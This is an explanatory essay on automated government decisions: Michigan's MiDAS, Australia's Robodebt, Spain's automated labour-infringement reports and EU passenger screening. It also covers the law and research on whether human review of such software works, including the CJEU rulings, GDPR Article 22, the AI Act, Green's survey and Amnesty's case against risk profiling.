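Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In February 2017, it made the change binding in an agreement with claimants who had sued in federal court. It announced the agreement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). After a review, the agency set out to refund $20.8 million.

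That sum understates the harm. Only 13 percent of the reversed cases that the agency described in May 2017 involved a refund. The others often involved none because the agency had not yet collected any of the penalty. A person who never paid might still have spent months accused of fraud.

Bridge Michigan reports a further payout in autumn 2022, a $20 million settlement of a class action. The settlement followed a ruling by Michigan's Supreme Court that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their right to due process. The state also awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

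### Spain's infringement reports without an inspector

Spain, which could have learned from both cases, set out its rules in *Real Decreto 688/2021*, a royal decree that took effect on 1 January 2022. According to the preamble, data analysis sometimes reveals a breach, especially of social security rules, that no official needs to investigate in person. The decree therefore lets the labour inspectorate's software issue an infringement report, the document that opens a penalty case against an employer.

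Before the software can issue reports, the head of the inspectorate must publish a notice listing the types of case in which it will be used. The notice must also name the bodies responsible for specifying, programming, supervising and checking the system, and the body that answers for its reports if someone challenges them. The head also issues an order for each batch of similar checks, stating the criteria to apply.

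Suppose the software compares two official databases and finds that a bakery registered a new worker three days after she started. It generates a report proposing a fine of €1,000. The report must describe the facts, explain how the inspectorate checked them and state that the process was automated. It carries the inspectorate's electronic seal instead of an inspector's signature.

The inspectorate has ten working days to notify the bakery, which then has 15 working days to choose what to do:

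- If it pays, the fine falls by 40 percent to €600 and the case ends. Payment counts as an admission, and the bakery gives up its right to an administrative appeal.
- If it does nothing, the report becomes the proposed decision.
- If it contests the facts, the file goes to an official with inspection powers.

An objection leads to this human review if the bakery cites facts that are not in the report, argues that the report describes the facts inadequately, or complains that it could not defend itself. If the worker started on Monday but someone had typed Friday, the bakery would be citing a fact that is not in the report, so an official would have to report on its objection. If that official is a subinspector and the alleged breach is serious, an inspector must also approve the official's report.

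The text is less clear about a purely legal objection. The bakery might accept both dates but argue that the registration rule does not apply to this kind of contract, an argument that fits none of the three grounds very well. Under the preamble, inspection staff will take part whenever someone must assess an employer's legal objections. An inspectorate that followed the preamble would therefore send the file to an inspector, but an employer cannot be sure of this from the article alone.

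The decree automates the report and, if nobody objects, the proposed decision, but it doesn't expressly automate the final decision. Under the ordinary rules, a separate authority makes that decision. It can confirm, change or reject the proposed fine, and must give reasons. An official may therefore see an uncontested case at the last stage. But the new chapter doesn't require that official to check the dates in the databases, and an official with hundreds of unopposed proposals would have little reason to do so.

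### Whether the software's facts count as true

Spain's law on labour penalties presumes that the facts officials establish in a properly drawn up report are accurate (Article 53.2, as quoted in the Boletín Oficial de Melilla, 2019). Employers can present evidence to dispute those facts. If an inspector writes that she saw four unregistered workers in a bakery's kitchen, for example, the bakery has to show that she was wrong.

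It is unclear whether an automated report enjoys the same presumption of accuracy, because the decree's chapter on automated reports does not mention it. Article 53.2 refers to facts that officials have established, which is hard to apply to a report that no official helped write. A Catalan court ruling from January 2013, quoted in another issue of the Boletín Oficial de Melilla (2019), limits the presumption to facts that the inspector has personally perceived. On that reading, an automated report has no such presumption, because nobody perceived the facts. But the ruling long predates the new procedure, so it does not settle the question.

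However, the software draws on official records, and a registration date in a government database may be better evidence than an inspector's memory of a busy kitchen. This is a reason to trust a particular record, unless the bakery shows that it contains a mistake, but not to presume that the software compared the right records or applied the right rule. It would be sensible to treat the data as ordinary evidence, which the authority has to defend if the employer disputes it.

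The presumption matters only if somebody contests the report. An employer who stays silent faces much the same outcome with or without it.

### Who loses when evidence is missing

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is missing or unclear. Under Australian law, the department had to prove that a debt existed. Austaxpolicy argues that Robodebt instead made people disprove alleged debts. The letters and the software's default shifted the burden in practice, although no statute had done so.

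The new burden was heavy because people had to document their earnings from up to five years earlier. The department's own website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 mismatches are real overpayments and 700 are innocent. Only about 40 percent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots of Robodebt, so suppose that 60 percent of each group, or 600 people in total, do not reply. The software raises debts against all 600, of whom 420 owe nothing. The other 280 innocent people reply, but a quarter of them can't find their payslips, which adds 70 false debts. If none of the 120 overpaid people who reply can clear themselves, the total is 790 debts, of which 490 are false.

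Now suppose staff ask the employers for pay records and raise a debt only if the records support it. Employers answer in 80 percent of cases. Staff find 240 of the 300 real overpayments and raise no false debts. The department loses the money in the other 60 cases and must pay for 1,000 inquiries, but 490 people avoid a demand for money they do not owe.

Michigan's review put the burden of proof back on the agency. When an employer would not supply weekly figures, the agency reversed the fraud finding, even though the finding might have been correct.

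Agencies need some rule for people who never reply, or anyone could avoid a debt by ignoring letters. Acting on silence is most defensible when the record proves the breach and the person could easily correct the record if it were wrong. The Spanish bakery comes close to this, since its registration date is the fact in dispute and it probably has the contract on hand. An annual wage total, by contrast, does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and a mismatch in weekly wages is even weaker evidence of intent to deceive.

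### Notice that people can use

A right to reply is of little use to people who don't know they have been accused. DHS wrote to former claimants at the addresses or online accounts in its records, but many had moved or no longer checked their messages. Some first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The notices also did not explain how the software had calculated the debt, so even people who received them could not easily find the mistake.

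The low response in the pilots was itself a warning. If 60 percent of people do not answer, an agency should find out why before it treats silence as agreement. It could telephone 200 of them at random and ask whether they received and understood the letter. The US tax authority has a milder version of this problem in its audits of refundable tax credits.

The Spanish report must include more useful information than a Robodebt notice, including the facts and how the inspectorate checked them. Employers are also likely to be easier to reach than people who left the benefit system years ago. A small firm could still miss a notice, and 15 working days is a short time to find an adviser.

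### When a person first looks

| | Older Australian practice | Robodebt | MiDAS, 2013–2015 | Spanish procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to find the missing evidence | department | claimant | claimant | employer, once the report is issued |
| If nobody replied | officer could ask the employer | debt | fraud finding | proposed decision |
| First full check by a person | before the debt | often only on review or appeal | often only on appeal | after an objection to the facts |

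An early check protects people who never complain. In the older Australian practice, an officer could discover that the woman in the example had stopped work in December, even if she hadn't answered the letter. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, people had to recognise the error and challenge it themselves. Those who struggled to do this because of illness, poor English or a lack of internet access were the most likely to be left with a false debt.

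The timing also affects what an agency learns. A compliance officer who finds the same mistake in 30 files can report it within a week. If the agency issues debts based on those 30 mistakes, perhaps three people appeal, and the tribunal hears their cases months apart. DHS habitually corrected each case and ignored the tribunal's reasons, so it lost even that information.

Spain's discount for early payment could hide errors in a similar way, though it also applies to inspectors' ordinary reports when the only penalty is a fine. The bakery can pay €600 now or contest a fine of €1,000. If its chance of winning is p, contesting costs it (1 − p) × €1,000 on average, so paying is cheaper unless p is above 40 percent. If an adviser charges €200 to contest the fine, p has to be above 60 percent, so a bakery with an even chance of winning would pay, and the payment would count as an admission.

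If enough employers reason in this way, the inspectorate could see few objections and conclude that its software is accurate. Judging the procedure requires knowing how many automated reports it has issued since January 2022, how many employers paid at once, and how often an inspector sided with those who objected. European data protection law limits some decisions that software makes alone about individuals, but it would not produce these figures. The inspectorate could estimate its error rate directly by having inspectors investigate a random sample of reports that employers had paid or ignored.

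## Air passenger screening and the duty of human review

In Spain, an inspector checks an automated accusation only if the employer disputes its facts. EU rules on air travel require a human check much earlier. Software compares passengers' bookings with police databases and risk criteria, and an official has to review every match before the police can act on it.

The EU's highest court upheld the air passenger screening system in 2022, although the software was wrong about at least five of every six people it flagged. The court accepted so many errors largely because it expected officials to catch them. Data protection and AI laws also rely on human review, which critics argue often fails.

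### From a booking to a match

An airline's record of a booking, known as a passenger name record (PNR), can include the passenger's contact details, route and method of payment. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016) requires airlines to send these records to a passenger information unit, an office each member state runs to receive them. The directive covers flights between the EU and other countries, and a state may add flights within the EU.

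Each unit can compare the records with databases, such as those of wanted people, or search them for passengers who fit preset criteria. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, quotes the European Commission's explanation that the criteria draw on intelligence and on past and current investigations. The criteria are meant to find criminals the police do not yet know about.

Suppose a unit screens a flight from Bogotá to Vienna. The software flags one passenger because her name and date of birth match an alert for a wanted woman. It flags another because he paid cash for a one-way ticket the day before departure, which fits a criterion for drug couriers. An official can settle the first case in minutes if the alert includes a passport number. The second case is harder to settle because nothing in the booking can show whether he is carrying drugs.

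Article 6 of the European Union directive requires an official to review each automated match individually "by non-automated means". The unit may pass the match to the police or another authority only after this review. That authority may not take a decision that seriously affects the passenger, such as an arrest, solely because of the automated result.

### Five wrong matches in six

In July 2017, a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law on passenger records. Belgium lets associations bring such challenges without an affected individual, as *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains. The Belgian court sent ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in June 2022 in case C-817/19.

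The CJEU took its error figure from a European Commission staff document (2020). In 2018 and 2019, officials who reviewed the matches rejected at least five out of six. The precision of the matches was therefore at most about 17 percent.

The CJEU held that errors on this scale limit the system's suitability for fighting terrorism and serious crime but do not make it unsuitable, because the system had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. The court added that suitability essentially depends on whether the human check works properly. Verfassungsblog points out that the judges did not say how many false matches would be too many.

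The error figure depends on the reviewers, because a match counts as an error when an official rejects it. In a hypothetical example, the software produces 600 matches, and 100 of them concern people worth investigating.

| | Careful reviewers | Hurried reviewers | Reviewers who approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches passed on | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| False matches passed on | 50 | 150 | 500 |
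| Matches rejected, and so counted as errors | 76% | 59% | 0% |
| False matches among those passed on | 34% | 61% | 83% |

If officials approved every match the software produced, the software would appear to make no mistakes. The high rejection rate in 2018 and 2019 is therefore good news in one respect, because it shows that officials were not doing this. It does not show that they rejected the right matches. To find that out, someone would have to recheck a random sample of both the rejected and the accepted matches.

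The figure also combines database matches with matches to preset criteria. If most of the errors were mistaken identities, officials could catch them fairly easily. Errors in the criteria are more worrying, because officials have less to check them against.

### Limits on the software

The directive allows units to use "relevant databases", a phrase that could cover almost anything. The CJEU was concerned that a unit might search intelligence files and build a detailed profile of people simply because they planned to fly. It therefore limited units to databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have issued alerts for. Units may use them only against terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel.

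The criteria must also be "pre-determined". The CJEU concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. It also worried that nobody might be able to tell why such a program had flagged a passenger. The official's review could then become pointless, and the passenger would struggle to challenge the result in court.

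The scope of the ban is debatable. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, reads it as a de facto ban on machine learning. On a narrower reading, a unit could train a model on old cases, freeze it and have staff approve every new version, since a frozen model does not change its own criteria. But if staff could not tell why the model had flagged someone, the CJEU's concern about opacity would still apply. A short decision tree might meet both objections, but a large neural network probably would not.

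The screening criteria may not rely on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or health. The CJEU extended this ban to neutral-looking criteria that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Units can instead consider how people prepare for a trip and travel, if experience suggests that the behaviour points to a serious crime. Buying a ticket with cash at the last minute might qualify, but a unit would have to check whether the criterion mostly caught migrant workers without bank cards.

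### Reasons a passenger can challenge

The CJEU also required states to give officials clear and objective criteria for verifying a match, as *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes. It required units to keep records of both the screening and the review, and said the authorities should prefer the official's conclusion if the official and the software disagree.

A passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to make an informed decision about whether to go to court. The authorities do not have to disclose the criteria themselves at the administrative stage, but if the case reaches court, the judges must be able to examine them.

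Telling the man who paid cash that the computer had flagged him would not be enough. A useful record would include which features of his booking produced the match, what the official checked and why she passed it on. He could then dispute a specific point, for example by showing that his employer had bought the ticket at short notice.

He can use these rights only if he knows about the match. Verfassungsblog infers from the ruling that authorities may have to notify people of confirmed matches. In 2023, neither the directive nor most national laws expressly required this. Authorities could avoid helping a real courier escape by notifying people after a search rather than before it.

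Belgium's Constitutional Court applied the ruling in October 2023 and annulled parts of the Belgian law. In March 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, was still urging states to adapt their rules. Lawsuits have continued, and Kuskonmaz (2026) describes the Belgian case as the first of several legal challenges to the directive.

Some of the required changes are easy to verify in a statute. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reports that the CJEU cut the time states may keep ordinary passengers' data from five years to six months. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a state may screen all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat. The quality of human review is much harder to verify, because a state could copy the ruling into law word for word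 and still give its officials two minutes to review each match.

### When a score is already a decision

Most oversight bodies have no special law on screening, so more general rules apply. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An algorithm that pre-screens job candidates is one example of automated decision-making (Future of Privacy Forum, 2022).

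An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Police forces come under a separate directive with similar limits.

An agency could evade a rule against "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve" and then claiming that a person had decided. European regulators have tried to prevent this by requiring human involvement to be meaningful.

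In December 2023 the CJEU considered another way of avoiding Article 22, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know about her score, and SCHUFA argued that any decision was the lender's. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, she could have been left without an explanation from either company, because the lender might be unable to explain the score and SCHUFA would say it had made no decision.

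The ruling could also affect public bodies, though this is an inference from a case about credit. If a contractor scores benefit claims and officials stop payment whenever the score is high, the score would probably count as the decision. A score that only moves a file up the audit queue is less likely to count, because an audit may not affect the claimant significantly enough. Even if officials nearly always agreed with the scores, that would not prove the scores were the decisions, since officials might have examined each file and reached the same conclusion.

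These categories may suit public decisions badly. Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024), a study of migration, asylum and mobility, criticises the current legal definitions of automated decision-making. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) offers a practical alternative, recommending that organisations presume a system is automated if its operators rely heavily on its recommendations. This is technical advice, not an interpretation of the law.

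### The AI Act's postponed duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

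The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. That could exempt many of the cases where a mistake does the most damage.

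None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including many in policing and public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act's bans on certain practices already apply, including one on predicting, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime.

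Article 14 may not apply to some of the tools described in earlier sections. The Act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules written by people, as simple passenger criteria and the Ukrainian procurement indicators do. Robodebt, which relied on a single arithmetic division, showed that such tools can cause just as much harm.

| Rule | Role of the human reviewer | Position in October 2026 |
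|---|---|---|
| PNR directive | reviews every match before the unit passes it on | applies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | takes a meaningful part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 | can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK data law of 2025 | intervenes if the person affected asks | applies |
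| ACUS recommendation | keeps the tool from displacing staff's judgement | advice only |

### Looser rules in Britain and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR's rule after leaving the EU, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the old rule, an organisation needed one of the three exceptions to let software alone make a significant decision. The new law generally allows this unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

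The Act also addresses the old loophole by treating a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. But the consequence is milder than before, because in most cases the agency may make such a decision and review it only if someone complains. People who never received the letter, or did not understand it, get no review, and the cases in Michigan and Australia showed that there can be many of them.

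The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. The Administrative Conference (ACUS) suggests that agencies disclose when an enforcement tool gave them a meaningful basis for action. This would help a person under investigation more than a right to human review that they do not know they need, but agencies can ignore the advice without penalty. People wrongly accused by software have to rely on broader protections such as due process, as Michigan's claimants did.

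### Forty-one policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that a token reviewer is enough to satisfy restrictions on solely automated decisions, and that these restrictions don't affect the many tools that already leave the final decision to a person. Giving officials real discretion is not enough either, because they often follow bad advice and reject good advice. In London, police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk assessments that recommended release, and kept more defendants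 in jail.

The policies that demand meaningful review do not define it precisely, but Green finds three common elements: reviewers should be able to disagree with the tool, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information. He argues that the evidence for each is poor. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

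His second argument is that a promise of human review makes a faulty tool seem safe enough for agencies to buy, and when the tool causes harm, managers can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

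In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because if a score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

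Green would make agencies justify a tool before they adopt it. An agency would have to show that the task suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is reliable, and that it improves staff decisions. The public or an elected body would then review the evidence and decide whether to approve the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which city departments publish a report and the council votes after a public meeting.

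Ten of the 41 documents in Green's survey concern two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, so the counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide. Much of his evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a reviewer cannot check at the time. A reviewer can much more easily check whether two people share a passport number. Green's argument is therefore stronger against the passenger criteria than against database matches, where a competent official can often establish whether a match is correct.

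His second argument would still apply even if the reviewers were perfect. The CJEU approved passenger screening despite its very high error rate because officials would review the matches, which is close to the pattern he describes. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the directive had survived. But the CJEU also restricted the databases, limited the use of learning systems and demanded grounds that a court can examine, so it did not rely on human review alone.

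### Amnesty's case for a ban

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further than Green, calling on governments to ban risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security, even when a person makes the final decision. Amnesty defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a rule, mainly from their resemblance to others rather than from anything specific they have done. The passenger criteria would probably count as profiling under that definition, but a match with a wanted person's passport would not.

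Amnesty's argument against human review applies even when reviewers make no mistakes. By the time an official opens the file, the software has selected whom to investigate. If the selection was unfair, a careful official can spare an innocent person a fine but can't undo the extra scrutiny.

Suppose, adapting an example from Amnesty, that a benefit agency has 10,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 have high healthcare costs, and that 5 percent of each group are overpaid. The agency's software flags high healthcare costs as suspicious, so half of its 1,000 checks go to that group. The agency checks one in two people with high costs, compared with one in 18 of the others. It finds 25 overpayments in each group, so the high-cost group, a tenth of all claimants, accounts for half of the known cases.

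If the agency trains its next model on those totals, the model will rate ill people as riskier. Amnesty calls this a feedback loop. The agency could avoid this error by comparing the share of checks that find an overpayment, which is 5 percent in both groups. But this would not compensate the chronically ill people it had already investigated for no good reason.

Amnesty prefers random selection, which gives everyone the same chance of being checked. It reports that a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism recommended the same change in May 2026. Random checks would also reduce selective verification.

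Random checks are a less practical substitute for profiling when violations are rare. If 5 percent of claimants are overpaid, 1,000 random checks find about 50 cases, and an agency might reasonably accept that rate to avoid discrimination. If one air passenger in 100,000 is a serious criminal, the agency would have to check 100,000 people at random to expect to find one. A ban on profiling at airports would therefore make the police depend more on alerts and tips, or on officers' hunches, which can also be discriminatory.

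Amnesty also claims that such profiling is inherently inaccurate, citing 133 academic publications and documented failures. The failures are real, but the claim is very broad. Amnesty says it also looked for more favourable research, but some of its evidence concerns predicting future crime, which is harder than spotting an error in a claim someone has already made. The argument about unfair selection is stronger because it would apply even to a fairly accurate tool.

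### Trained, timed and measured review

The EDPS agrees with much of this criticism but still considers human review worthwhile if organisations support it properly. Drawing on earlier research, it says reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge a result, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job.

Reviewers lacked such support in Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Every job seeker formally had a human adviser who could change the category, but advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

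Training should include the tool's mistakes. The EDPS cites research in which people who had experienced failures during training later showed less automation bias. This qualifies Green's pessimism, although he doubts only that training can eliminate the bias, and accepts that it can reduce it. A passenger unit could train reviewers on past matches that were wrongly confirmed, such as those between two travellers with the same name and birth date.

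Reviewers also need enough time. If a unit receives 600 matches a week and a proper check takes 15 minutes, the checks take 150 hours, which requires four officials working 37.5 hours a week. With two officials, each match gets seven and a half minutes, even if the law requires a proper check. The CJEU held that units must have the staff and resources for their reviews.

A second reviewer can catch more errors if she works independently of the first. Suppose one official wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches, so that 50 out of 500 get through. If a second official with the same error rate checks those 50 independently, only five remain. If she sees her colleague's decision and accepts it without checking half the time, 27 or 28 remain. The EDPS therefore distinguishes between reviewers who work in sequence and reviewers who work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. Requiring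 two confirmations also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each official wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, the pair will lose almost 10 percent.

It is hard to measure whether human review is independent. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats this rate as a reason to ask whether officers were using their own judgement, not as proof that they weren't. To find out, an auditor needs to know how many of the accepted recommendations were wrong.

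Airport security tests screeners with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images they see, then immediately shows them whether they caught or missed the threat. This keeps screeners alert when real weapons are rare and gives managers a record of their performance.

A passenger unit could do the same with database matches by planting alerts for people who resemble a traveller but have a different passport number. The preset criteria are harder to test, because a planted booking has no correct answer to compare with the reviewer's decision. A unit would have to follow a random sample of matches to the criteria, including those that officials rejected, and find out whether border checks or later investigations revealed a serious crime. If the criteria found hardly anyone, having better reviewers would not justify keeping them.
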